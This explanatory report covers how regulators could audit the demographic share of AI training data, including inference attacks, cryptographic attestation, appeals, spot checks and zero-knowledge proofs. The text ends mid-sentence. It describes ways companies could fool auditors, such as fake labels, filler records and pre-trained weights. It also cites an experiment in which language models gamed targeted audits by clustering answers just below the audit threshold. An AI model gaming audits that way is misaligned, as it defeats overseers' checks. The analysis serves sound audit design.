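One source of evidence is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which developers often publish so that customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers are built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of these merges, which reveals which pairs were common.

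Suppose pair A occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in English and 10 times in computer code, while pair B occurs 5 times in English and 25 in code. If the tokenizer merged A before B, A must have been at least as common in the mixture. With e as the share of English,

30e + 10(1 − e) ≥ 5e + 25(1 − e)

so e is at least 37.5%. Thousands of merges give many such constraints, and the method finds the shares that violate them least. In tests on mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For sources of English text, such as books and Wikipedia, which share most of their vocabulary, it was above one point.

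The method estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English and that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code. However, the data used to build a tokenizer can differ from the data used to pretrain the model. For the first Llama model, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, but the developers reported that they made up 4.5% of the pretraining data. A developer could also build a tokenizer on any mixture it wanted an auditor to see.

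*Train It and Forget It* (2025) treats the published list of merges as a security risk and argues that a model can run without it. Withholding the list would also make outside audits harder, though perhaps not impossible. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate each category's share of the training data using only the vocabulary and each token's number, which usually follows the merge order. On SmolLM, an open model with published data, their estimates had an average relative error of about 6%, or 3 percentage points for a true share of 50%. They could not check the method on ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek because the developers have not released the training data.

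Like PropInfer, *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses generated text, but it corrects for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of web text as web but mislabels 20% of book text as web. If it labels 76% of a model's output as web, the true share of web text, w, satisfies 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.76, so w is 80%. The same correction could be useful in counting patients.

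The score for an estimate is its overlap with the published mixture, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, overlap was about 95% for three of the four models tested and 79% for the fourth. It fell to between 62 and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. On OLMo-3, a newer open model held back for a final test, overlap was 86%. Much of that came from web text, which made up 77% of the data. The estimate for books was 3%, but their true share was 13%.

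The result also depends heavily on the prompt. For one OLMo model, overlap was 94% with neutral prompts and 23% with prompts that asked for explanations.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that combines a model's output with known relationships between training mixtures and performance. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that language models contain hints of how often terms occurred in their pretraining data.

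None of these methods estimates the share of women in a pretraining corpus. It is unclear what that share would mean, because a web page may mention dozens of people or none, whereas a patient's dialogue concerns one person. The closest result is an experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which the estimated shares of toxic text in small models' training data were 8, 12 and 23% when the true shares were 5, 10 and 20%.

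### Defences that would mislead an auditor

A company may have good reasons to hide a group's share of its training data. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats many people with HIV and fears stigma if this becomes known. But a method that prevents outsiders from estimating the share also prevents an honest auditor from doing so.

One such defence is to change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words with the probabilities it learned. Lower values favour the most likely words, and higher values make the choice more even. The table shows the estimated share of women for Llama-3 with whole-dialogue training.

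| True share of women | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 20% | 42% | 46% |
| 50% | 52% | 45% | 54% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 87% | 65% | 69% |

At a temperature of 1.5, a dataset that is 30% women appears to be 42% women, which would fall inside a window of 40 to 60%. The company might cause this unintentionally by raising the temperature to make the chatbot's answers more varied. A regulator with the weights can avoid this by running the model at a temperature of 1.

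A defence that changes the weights is harder to avoid. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind PropInfer, describes how to train the finished model to generate patients in whatever proportion the company chooses. If the model generates too few women, one version of the method shows it pairs of outputs and trains it to prefer those about women. The other rewards outputs about women until their share is close to the target.

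For Llama-1 with whole-dialogue training and a target of 50%, the average error of counting rose from 3.5 points to 17 points with the first version and 14 with the second. The estimates were typically within about 4 points of the target, so a company with 30% women in its data would usually appear compliant. The quality of the medical answers hardly changed, and the first version took less than half an hour on two processors.

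The defence only partly hides the group shares. It raised the error of estimates from word frequencies from 3 points to between 7 and 8, and counting was somewhat more accurate when the auditor used openings that the company had not trained against. The researchers acknowledge that the method could hide demographic bias that ought to be visible, but judge that the benefits outweigh this risk.

Ordinary post-training, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe, could accidentally have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues warn that it can shift a model's output away from its original data mixture. An unexpected estimate is therefore weak evidence that a company tried to deceive anyone.

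Companies can also alter the text before training. *QuanText* describes a system that picks new proportions close to the true ones and has a language model rewrite the records to match, for instance by changing a male patient's dialogue into a female patient's. If a company trained on the rewritten dialogues, an auditor could correctly estimate their make-up but still get the make-up of the original patients wrong.

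As with classifiers, differential privacy protects individual patients without hiding a group's share of the training data. In the *QuanText* experiments, text generated by models fine-tuned with differential privacy still revealed group shares with little error.

If a model has gone through post-training, the regulator could ask for the copy saved just before it and use that copy to estimate the group's share of patients. The regulator would then need evidence that the product came from that copy. A company that wants to keep the share secret from everyone else could instead leave its defences against such estimates in place and give the regulator a cryptographic proof of the share, based on a count of the hidden records.

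## Counting and training on secret-shared data

Duddu and colleagues built an attestation in which two servers count the records from each group in the company's secret-shared training data, then train the model on the same hidden records. The count is exact, but training takes hundreds of times longer than usual.

### Adding up the pieces

Suppose the company has four scans, three of them from women, and records the patients' sex as 1, 0, 1, 1. It splits each number into two pieces that add up to it modulo 1000, so only the last three digits of a sum matter.

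| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's pieces | 412 | 907 | 55 | 630 | 4 |
| Server B's pieces | 589 | 93 | 946 | 371 | 999 |
| Hidden values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Server A's pieces add up to 2,004, which leaves 4 modulo 1,000, and server B's add up to 1,999, which leaves 999. Together, 4 and 999 make 1,003, which leaves 3, the number of women. The modulus has to be larger than any possible count, since 1,200 women would be counted here as 200. Duddu and colleagues used CrypTen, Facebook's software for machine learning on secret-shared data. It works modulo 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software works.

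The regulator only needs to know whether the count meets the requirement, so the servers don't reveal the count itself. Suppose at least two of the four scans must come from women. Server A subtracts 2 from its sum, which leaves 2, and server B keeps its 999. The hidden total is now 1, so the company has one more scan from a woman than it needs. If all four scans had to come from women, the hidden total would be 999, which stands for −1 because the upper half of the range represents negative numbers.

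The servers therefore need only the sign of the hidden total. No server can read the sign from its own pieces, and exchanging the pieces would reveal the count. So the servers split the pieces again, into hidden binary digits, and add these digit by digit. The first digit of the result is 1 if the total is negative. For a range of 40 to 60%, the servers make one such comparison for each limit.

Because the count is exact, the regulator can make the window as narrow as it likes, such as 48 to 52%.

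Comparing and training also require multiplication, which is harder than addition because neither server can do it alone. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers use random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into pieces beforehand. They reveal only the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b, and then use the identity

xy = c + εb + δa + εδ

Suppose x is 6, y is 7, a is 20 and b is 31, so c is 620. The servers reveal −14 and −24, from which anyone who doesn't know a and b can learn nothing about x and y. The right-hand side is 620 − 434 − 480 + 336, which equals 42. Each server calculates only its own piece of that answer.

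### The procedure

The attestation has five steps.

1. The company splits its training records and the model's initial weights into pieces and sends one piece of each to each server.
2. The servers count the women and compare the count with the required value.
3. The servers train the model on the same pieces.
4. Each server sends the regulator its piece of the result of the comparison and its pieces of the trained weights.
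5. The regulator adds up the pieces. A result of 1 means that the data passed, and the weights are those of a model trained on that data.

The servers use the same pieces for the count and the training, so the company can't swap datasets between the two. If it submits a balanced selection of 4,000 scans, the servers also train on those scans.

The company takes no part after the first step, because if it ran the computation with the regulator, it could reverse the result. Suppose each holds one piece of the result, a single bit, and the two bits are added modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the data fail the check, the true result is 0, and the company and the regulator might each hold a 1. If the company changes its piece to 0, the regulator gets 1, which is a pass. The company can tell from its own data whether the check will fail, so it knows when to do this.

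Protocols with malicious security prevent such tampering, for example by attaching a code to each piece that no longer matches if someone alters the piece. Duddu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to be practical here, which seems right for training but too pessimistic for the count. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) timed a two-party protocol of this kind on a similar task, checking that every value in a dataset lies within a permitted range. With 100,000 records per party, the check took between 35 and 103 seconds. A company and a regulator could probably count a few thousand scans in less time, without outside servers.

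### Whom each side has to trust

Anyone who holds both sets of pieces can reconstruct every record. Duddu and colleagues propose having two different companies run the servers, since data protection law would forbid them to share the data with each other. They cite Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which already uses this approach to collect usage statistics.

The law would deter the servers' operators from pooling their pieces, but patients could not tell if they did. An intruder who broke into both servers would also get all the data. The arrangement therefore protects patients much less if both servers run in the same cloud account or have the same administrator.

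The company's data stay secret as long as the two servers don't pool their pieces, but the regulator gets a correct result only if neither server tampers with it. A server operator paid by the company could reverse the result, just as the company itself could. The regulator therefore has little reason to believe the result if the company chooses both servers, but if the regulator chooses both, the company may worry that its data will be exposed. The regulator could instead run one server itself and agree with the company on who runs the other.

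CrypTen also relies on a third party that Duddu and colleagues leave out of their description. This party generates the random numbers for each multiplication, and it could expose the data by giving those numbers to one of the servers. In the example above, a server that knows a is 20 can add it to the −14 and get the hidden 6. Knott and colleagues chose this design for speed and planned to add methods that don't need the third party.

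### What the training costs

The share check transfers only about 0.01 GB of data. Duddu and colleagues also trained three small networks securely, one on X-rays and two on census records. Each network took 1,081 to 2,110 seconds to train and required transferring 229 to 1,438 GB. They could not test the citation network because they found no suitable software for securely training that type of network.

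They had trained ordinary shadow models for the same tasks in about 3 to 10 seconds each, so secure training took roughly 100 to 700 times as long. Knott and colleagues found a similar slowdown of about 300 to 1,000 times when running trained text and speech models.

Much of the overhead comes from comparisons. Neurons in these networks typically replace negative values with zero, so the servers must find the sign of each hidden value. The X-ray network has 192 such neurons, so training it on 3,600 scans for 100 passes takes about 69 million comparisons, whereas checking the share of women takes two.

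The servers also need a fast connection. At one gigabit per second, transferring 1,438 GB takes more than three hours, and two companies in different cities would lose further time waiting for each other's messages. (The speed tests by Knott and colleagues ran all the parties on a single machine.)

The X-ray network was small because a pre-trained network had already extracted the features from the scans. Training a whole image network would take far longer. Two parties using CrypTen needed 2.49 seconds to classify one image with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. At that speed, 100 passes through 3,600 scans would take more than ten days, not counting the time needed to adjust the weights. Newer processors should be faster than the 2016 model used in that test, but they don't reduce the amount of data the parties have to transfer.

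*Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2021) reports training a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, and with 99% accuracy in under an hour. It also includes experiments that show training with malicious security is possible, at least on a small scale.

### Fake records and false labels

Duddu and colleagues give false accept and false reject rates of zero for their cryptographic attestation. These rates are correct for the data the company submits, but the servers receive only random-looking pieces of that data and can't check whether the records are real or the labels are true.

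The company could even submit a label other than 0 or 1. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 scans come from women, and it records the sex of one male patient as 3,000 instead of 0. The labels then add up to 5,000, and the data pass at 50%. The check Duddu and colleagues describe would not catch this, because it consists only of additions and a comparison. The servers could catch it by multiplying each label by the label minus one and checking that the result is zero, which is true only for 0 and 1. This takes one extra multiplication per scan.

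Plausible but false labels are harder to catch. The X-ray model doesn't use the patient's sex as an input, so relabelling men as women would change the count without changing the model. In the census data, sex is an input, so false labels could make the model less accurate. Lying is therefore easiest when only the audit uses the attribute.

A company could also add filler. Suppose it has 8,000 scans from men and 2,000 from women, and adds 6,000 blank images labelled as women's. The servers count 8,000 records labelled as women's out of 16,000 and train on all of them. They do both computations correctly, but the model has learned about women's hands from only 2,000 scans.

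Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't stop a company from submitting the wrong data, but they argue that this is harmless because, if the substituted data meet the requirement, the servers still produce a model trained on compliant data. This holds if the company substitutes other genuine scans, since the model the regulator approves was then trained on a balanced set. It doesn't hold for filler or false labels, which can make an unbalanced set pass the check.

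Secrecy makes these tricks harder to detect. A regulator that could see the scans would immediately notice 6,000 blank images. Knott and colleagues warn that computing on hidden data can make it harder to control quality and to find records planted to corrupt a model.

To keep out fake records, the regulator could require the data to come from a trusted source, such as the hospitals that took the X-rays. Each hospital could split its scans and labels into pieces and digitally sign every piece. The company would pass the pieces to the servers, and each server would check the signatures on the pieces it received. The company could still leave scans out, but it couldn't invent or relabel any.

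The signatures would cover the original scans, but the network trains on features extracted from them. If the company extracted the features itself, the servers could not check whether they came from the signed scans. Instead, the hospitals could extract and sign the features, or the servers could extract them from the hidden scans. The servers would take about two and a half hours to do this for 3,600 scans at the speed measured for ResNet-18.

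Signatures also don't help if the hospital's own records are wrong, or if the hospital wants the product approved. The regulator could deal with both problems by inspecting a random sample. After the company has submitted its data, the servers would choose some records at random and reveal them to an inspector, who would compare them with the patients' files. If 5% of the labels were false, a sample of 60 records would include at least one false label with 95% probability. With the 6,000 blank images, ten records would almost certainly be enough. The drawback is that the inspector would see the sampled patients' scans.

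### Weights that have already learned

The company could also cheat through the initial weights, which it supplies along with the data. These weights are normally random, but the company could submit weights it had already trained on skewed data. The servers would then train the model a little further on a small balanced set, and the regulator would receive a model that had learned mostly from data nobody had counted.

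Duddu and colleagues consider two ways for the company to cheat at this stage, withdrawing from the process and submitting different data, but not this one. The servers can't detect it, because they see the weights only as secret shares. A simple remedy is to have the servers generate the initial weights from a random number chosen after the company has submitted its data. If the product builds on a pre-trained network, the regulator could require one that anyone can download, and the servers could load the public copy.

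The regulator also has to approve the training settings. With a learning rate close to zero, for example, the servers could train on the whole dataset without noticeably changing the model.

### Is the certified model the one on sale?

The company normally already has a model that it trained on its own computers and wants to sell. The servers then train a second one. To connect the two, Duddu and colleagues propose a fidelity check, in which the regulator sends both models arbitrary inputs and confirms that their outputs are equal. They assume that the two models will be perfectly equivalent if the company shares its training settings.

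That is doubtful, because the servers calculate differently from ordinary computers. By default, CrypTen rounds every number to a multiple of 1/65,536. The X-ray network's setting for shrinking the weights slightly at each training step is 0.0001, but the nearest available value is 7/65,536, about 7% too high. Adjustments to the weights smaller than about 0.000008 can disappear in the rounding.

CrypTen also approximates functions that can't be calculated with addition and multiplication alone. For the exponential function, it uses (1 + x/n)ⁿ, which approaches eˣ as n grows. With n = 256 and x = 1, this gives 2.713 instead of 2.718. Occasionally, a hidden sum can also exceed the modulus without either server being able to detect it, which makes the result completely wrong.

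Knott and colleagues measured the combined effect by running a text classifier with the same weights in CrypTen and in ordinary software. The squared error was below 0.04% of the squared output, which allows for typical differences of up to 2%. Training repeats such calculations many times, and each step starts from the slightly different weights produced by the previous one, so a model trained in CrypTen can drift further from one trained in ordinary software.

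The regulator would therefore have to accept small differences between the outputs, but how small is not obvious. Models trained on different mixes can also give similar answers, which is why Suri and colleagues needed many scans and shadow models to tell them apart. If the regulator allows too much difference, a company could have a balanced model certified and sell a skewed one. To set the limit, the regulator could train pairs of models on its own data, one with each training method, and measure how much the two disagree when they are trained on the same data and when they are trained on different mixes.

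A safer solution is for the company to sell the model that the servers trained. The regulator already has that model's weights and can check that the product's weights match them exactly. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, a securely trained network came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of the same network trained normally. But the company would have to repeat the secure training for every update, and for a large model even the first training run may be impractical.

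The regulator receives the trained weights in either case, so this attestation hides the data but not the model. Reading the weights brings the same risks to patients as it does with the attestation classifier. The servers could instead keep the weights split among them and run the model on the regulator's test inputs. For a network like ResNet-18, 1,000 test images would take about 40 minutes. The regulator would then have only the outputs to compare, and would again have to decide how much difference to accept.

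### Tests richer than a share

Checking one proportion at a time can miss a serious imbalance. Suppose a dataset of 400 scans is split evenly between women and men, and evenly between younger and older patients, but only 20 scans are from young women and only 20 are from older men. The dataset would pass any check on sex or age alone, so the regulator has to test both attributes together.

HOLMES, by Chang and colleagues, can run such tests on hidden data. They designed the system for organisations such as banks that want to train a model together and first need to check each other's data. It can test averages, how widely values vary and how records are distributed across several attributes at once. It stays secure even if all the other participants cheat together, and it needs no outside servers to count the records.

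For several attributes, a standard method is Pearson's chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (count − expected count)² / expected count

If the 400 scans should divide equally among the four combinations of sex and age, each should have 100. The actual counts are 20, 180, 180 and 20, so χ² is 256. The data fail the test because this is far above the usual limit for four groups, about 7.8.

Counting can be slow because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. In a bank's marketing data, combining age, job, marital status and education gave 37,500 groups. To avoid revealing which group a customer belongs to, a straightforward protocol has to update every group's count for each record, which would take about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day.

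HOLMES replaces these counts with 200 running totals. It assigns each group a random series of 200 values, each +1 or -1, and for every record it adds the group's series to the totals. The distance between these totals and those expected from a balanced dataset closely approximates the distance between the full sets of counts. For two banks with a combined 82,376 records, the four-attribute test took 22 seconds and the whole set of tests took 29 seconds.

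HOLMES also saves time by dividing up the work. Each participant calculates the statistics of its own data and proves in zero knowledge that they are correct, so the joint computation only has to combine the results. To make sure that nobody uses one dataset for the tests and another for the training, the participants choose a random number β after everyone has submitted their data. They then calculate

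r + x₁β + x₂β² + x₃β³ + …

from both copies of the data, where r is a random number that hides the result. If the copies differ anywhere, the results will almost certainly differ too. This check took less than a hundredth of a second. A regulator could use it to connect a count that the company proves directly with training that the servers carry out.

The chi-squared test is a poor substitute for an acceptance window, however, because its result depends on the size of the dataset. If the target is 50% women, a dataset of a million records with 50.2% women would fail, because its χ² of 16 exceeds the limit of 3.8. A dataset of fifty records with 60% women would pass, with a χ² of 2. A regulator that cares about the size of an imbalance should set limits on each group's share instead.

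Each test also reveals whether the data passed, and a series of tests can reveal much more. A regulator could determine the share of women to within one percentage point with about seven yes-or-no questions, halving the possible range each time. Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or agreeing on a list of permitted ones. Some leakage may be unavoidable when two parties each hold a sample and test whether the samples come from the same population. Andoni, Malkin and Shekel Nosatzki (2018), in *Two Party Distribution Testing*, argue that such a test must reveal a little about the samples when the two populations are neither identical nor clearly different, and they limit this leakage to one bit.

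In HOLMES, the participants submit their data before they learn which tests the others will run. This could also help against fake records. A company knows the required share of women in advance and can add fake records to match it, but it can't easily prepare for a surprise test of whether the scans labelled as women's show bone sizes typical of women's hands.

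## Screening with inference and falling back on cryptography

The classifier that uses model weights is wrong too often to be used alone, and training on secret-shared data takes too long to repeat for every company. Duddu and colleagues combine the two. The classifier checks every company's model, and only some companies go on to the cryptographic check, in which two servers count the hidden records and train a model on them.

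Which companies go on to the cryptographic check depends on the error the regulator wants to limit. If it fixes the false accept rate at 5%, few non-compliant companies pass the inference test, and a company that fails can appeal to the cryptographic check. If it fixes the false reject rate at 5%, nearly every compliant company passes, and the regulator spot-checks some of the companies that passed.

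### Appeals by rejected companies

Suppose 100 companies sell models that predict income from census data. The regulator requires the training data to be 50% women, give or take ten points, and 80 of the companies comply. At a false accept rate of 5%, the classifier passes 1 of the 20 non-compliant companies and 13% of the compliant ones, or about 10. The other 70 compliant companies appeal, and they all win because the servers count exactly. The regulator approves 81 companies in total, including one that does not comply.

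The appeals cut the false reject rate from 87% to zero, but the false accept rate stays at 5% because a company that passed has no reason to appeal. *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* (2024) describes the same weakness in disputes over US social security benefits, where only the claimant can appeal and so nobody challenges a decision in the claimant's favour.

Duddu and colleagues calculate the expected cost per company as

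cost = (cost of classifier) + P × (cost of cryptographic check)

where P is the share of companies that go on to the cryptographic check. They drop the first term because the classifier costs so little by comparison. In the example P is 0.7, so the servers train 70 models instead of 100. At the speeds they measured, those 70 would take 21 to 41 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for other required shares of women, always with 80 compliant companies out of 100.

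| Data and required share | Compliant companies that pass the classifier | Cryptographic checks if only compliant companies appeal | Cryptographic checks if every rejected company appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 50% | 10 | 70 | 89 |
| X-rays, 50% | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Census, 80% | 47 | 33 | 52 |
| X-rays, 30% | 79 | 1 | 20 |
| Census, 100% | 80 | 0 | 19 |

Screening saves the most where the required share is extreme and the least where the regulator asks for something close to balance.

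Even the saving of 30 checks in the first row overstates the classifier's benefit. Twenty of the 30 companies that skip the cryptographic check are non-compliant. One of them passes the classifier by mistake, and the other 19 fail it and don't appeal because they would lose. If the regulator had no classifier and put everyone through the cryptographic check, those 20 would have had little reason to apply. The classifier therefore saves only the 10 checks on compliant companies that pass it, and using it leads the regulator to approve one company it should have refused.

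Duddu and colleagues report that the combined scheme uses fewer resources than the cryptographic check alone across their datasets and required shares, with the fewest at the extremes. The first finding is nearly guaranteed, since P can reach 1 only if the classifier rejects everyone. They also ran these tests with the classifier they had retrained to resist altered models. For X-rays at 50% women, that classifier would send 46 compliant companies to appeal instead of 38. They could not train securely on the citation networks, so a company rejected there would have no cryptographic check to appeal to.

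### Who would appeal

The paper's text assumes that only wrongly rejected companies appeal, but its cost formula counts every rejected company as appealing. This is why the last two columns of the table differ.

A good argument for the text's version comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995), which explains appeals courts as a way to use what the losing side knows about a mistake. If mostly wronged parties appeal, the higher court corrects errors at low cost because it hears only a fraction of the cases. Similarly, a company can count the women in its own data, so it knows whether an exact check would clear it. But Shavell's argument depends on only a small fraction of cases being appealed, and with census data at 50% women, 70 of the 80 compliant companies would appeal.

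A non-compliant company might appeal anyway if it thinks it can pass with false data, since the servers can't check whether the hidden records are real or correctly labelled. The regulator should therefore consider how likely a rejected company is to be non-compliant. For X-rays at 30% women, the classifier rejects 1 compliant company and 19 non-compliant ones, so the regulator should be suspicious of an appeal and could insist on inspecting a sample of the records. For census data at 50%, 70 of the 89 rejected companies are compliant, so a rejection is only weak evidence of non-compliance.

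Some honest companies won't appeal. A small firm may find the secure training too expensive, and a firm that has already deleted its patients' ethnic labels, as Article 4a requires, has nothing for the servers to count. If only half of the 70 appealed, the final false reject rate would be 44% rather than zero.

A rejected company could also skip the appeal, retrain its model from a different random start and apply again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, a non-compliant company would be more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. The attempts are probably not independent, since the data stay the same, but a regulator would still be wise to limit them.

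### Spot checks on accepted companies

Now suppose the regulator fixes the false reject rate at 5% for the same 100 census companies. The classifier passes 76 of the 80 compliant ones. It rejects only 23% of the non-compliant ones, about 5 of the 20, so the regulator provisionally approves 91 companies, 15 of them wrongly. (The retrained classifier does slightly worse, rejecting 18%.)

The regulator then picks some of the approved companies at random and puts them through the cryptographic check. A company that refuses has to count as failing, or every guilty company would refuse. The number of wrong approvals the regulator catches follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a fixed pool without putting anything back:

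P(catching t) = C(z, t) × C(N − z, n − t) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of accepted companies, z is how many of them are non-compliant, n is how many the regulator checks, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

If 10 of 100 accepted companies should have been rejected and the regulator checks 30 of the 100, it catches 3 of the 10 on average. It has a 28% chance of catching exactly 3, a 37% chance of catching fewer, and about a 2% chance of catching none.

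To predict the new false accept rate, Duddu and colleagues subtract the most likely number of catches, which is 3 here. This can mislead when wrong approvals are rare. If only 2 of the 100 accepted companies were non-compliant, the most likely result of 30 checks would be no catches, so the predicted rate wouldn't change, even though the regulator would have a 51% chance of catching at least one. Subtracting the average number of catches, n × z / N, is simpler and avoids this problem.

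Checking a random 30% of the accepted companies removes, on average, only 30% of the wrong approvals. Duddu and colleagues are right that spot checks lower the false accept rate and take less work than checking everyone, but the rate falls only in proportion to the number of checks. In the census example, cutting wrong approvals from 15 to 1 would take about 85 spot checks. The appeals scheme reaches the same false accept rate with 70 appeals, provided that only compliant companies appeal, and it leaves no honest company rejected. For X-rays at 50% women, the figures are 71 spot checks and 38 appeals.

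A regulator also has to choose n without knowing z. Duddu and colleagues measure z on the regulator's own test models, whose composition it knows, and plot the false accept rate against cost for different numbers of checks. Among real applicants, z depends on how many are non-compliant and on how well the regulator's data match theirs. The regulator can estimate it from random checks. If 3 of 30 fail, about 10% of approvals are wrong, and if z was 2% on the test models, the regulator should suspect its classifier.

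### Choosing whom to check

Repeated checks catch more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of detecting a violation over c rounds as

1 − (1 − d × m/n)ᶜ

for an auditor who inspects m of n items and notices a fault with probability d. In its example, an auditor who looks at 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of faults has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one year and 69% over three.

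If the data submitted are genuine, the cryptographic check catches every offender it is applied to (d = 1). A regulator who checks 30% of companies each time would have a 66% chance of catching a given offender within three rounds. Under the AI Act, a certificate for a product such as a medical device can last five years, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. At that interval, three rounds tied to certification would span ten years.

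*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends concentrating inspections where faults are likely. Here that would mean checking companies whose classifier scores only just cleared the pass mark. This should help catch honest mistakes and careless offenders, but a company that altered its model to raise its score would be checked last.

An experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) suggests that this worry is reasonable. Language models were trained against an imperfect automatic grader, and a more trusted grader audited some of their answers. Some audits were random, and others targeted answers on which two graders disagreed by more than a threshold. The two kinds improved the models about equally per audit. But under targeted audits, an excess 3.7% of answers fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. Companies aren't language models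 in training, but they have at least as much reason to stay just outside the range that triggers a check. A regulator could split its checks between low scorers and companies chosen at random.

### Rejection without appeal

In the spot-check scheme, Duddu and colleagues give rejected companies no way to appeal, on the grounds that only 5% of compliant companies are affected. That would be hard to defend in the EU, because Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies.

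Market surveillance authorities have similar obligations under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which also covers AI systems. Before acting against a company, an authority must normally give it at least ten working days to respond. The authority must also state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company what remedies it has. A low score from a classifier is a poor ground, particularly when nobody can say which feature of the model's weights produced it.

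The regulator has little reason to refuse appeals. In the census example, appeals would add 4 cryptographic checks if only compliant companies appealed, or 9 if every rejected company did.

### Who pays for an appeal

The cost formulas do not specify who pays. If companies pay for their own appeals, then in the first census example 70 honest companies pay because the classifier is inaccurate, while 10 other honest companies pay nothing. The charge would fall hardest on small firms and on companies whose models are expensive to train.

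If the regulator pays for the cryptographic check, it has a reason to improve the classifier, but non-compliant companies lose nothing by appealing in the hope of a mistake. A refundable deposit seems better than making either side always pay. The company pays in advance and gets its money back if the servers confirm its claim, so an honest company bears only the delay and the work of preparing its data.

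EU law already partly works this way. Regulation 2019/1020 lets countries authorise their surveillance authorities to reclaim the full cost of their work on non-compliant products, including testing. A company found to comply would owe nothing under that rule. Notified bodies, however, normally charge the developer for an assessment whatever the result.

### Whether penalties could replace checks

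A regulator who can't afford many checks might try to make each one more frightening. The simplest model, also in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is that a company complies if

k < ρ × (F + L)

where k is what compliance costs, ρ is the probability of detection, F is the fine and L is whatever else the company loses when caught.

Suppose collecting enough women's records would cost a company €500,000. Spot-checking 30% of accepted companies would deter it from cheating only if the fine and other losses together exceeded about €1.7 million. If they came to €7.5 million, spot-checking 7% would be enough.

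That figure is the AI Act's maximum fixed fine for giving authorities or notified bodies misleading information in reply to a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The alternative maximum is 1% of turnover, and the lower of the two applies to small companies. A firm with a turnover of €5 million would therefore be fined at most €50,000, a tenth of what it saved by cheating. L matters far more than F for such a firm, since the authorities can order it to withdraw its product.

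The model also has a fixed rate of checking, but a regulator may adjust it. If fines rise and most companies comply, checks find little and the regulator is tempted to cut them, which makes cheating attractive again. Game theorists call the result the paradox of penalties. In equilibrium, a larger penalty lowers the rate of inspection, while the rate of violations depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards (*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026). In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

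So penalties would probably let a regulator check fewer companies without necessarily making more of them comply. A regulator could avoid this by committing in advance, for example by publishing a minimum rate of checks and choosing which companies to check by public lottery.

How far it could safely lower that rate is unclear. *Audit Games* (2013) builds on the economist Gary Becker's idea of balancing the costs of crime, detection and punishment, and offers algorithms for setting inspections and punishments together. But the methods in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) don't yet cover noisy verification or richer penalties, and the weight-reading classifier is noisy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones when the expected fine was the same, which is some reason not to rely on a few large fines.

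The regulator should base a fine of any size only on the cryptographic check or an inspection of the data. If it fined every census company that the classifier rejected when the required share of women was 50%, 70 of the 89 fines would go to companies that had complied.

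## Zero-knowledge proofs over a committed training set

Duddu and colleagues' cryptographic check needs two outside servers and leaves the regulator with a copy of the trained weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both. The company does all the computing itself and publishes a short file, which anyone can use to check a claim about the company's hidden data and model.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind called ZkAudit. ZkAudit covers both the make-up of the data and the link between the data and the model.

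### How ZkAudit works

In the first stage, the company proves how it trained the model.

1. It computes a commitment to each training record and publishes the list.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which training goes through the records.
3. The company trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public pre-trained model, and produces proofs that cover every training step.
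4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, which can come much later, an auditor sends a question as a function F(data, weights). The company computes the answer and publishes it with a proof that it used the same data and weights as before.

The second step is there because a dishonest trainer could exploit the order of the records, which can influence what a model learns. The third stops the company from secretly starting with weights it has already trained, which it could do with secret sharing.

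If the company published a plain hash of each scan as its commitment, anyone with a copy of a patient's scan could hash it and check the list to learn whether the patient was in the training set. Mixing a random number into each commitment prevents this.

To prove a training step, the company writes the calculation as a grid of whole numbers, with rules that link the cells. A rule can require two cells to be equal, a row to satisfy an equation, or a group of cells to appear in a fixed table. For example, a row for an addition holds the terms and their total, and its rule is that the total minus the terms equals zero.

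The grid has no fractions, so division takes an extra number. To show that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the company supplies a remainder r that satisfies

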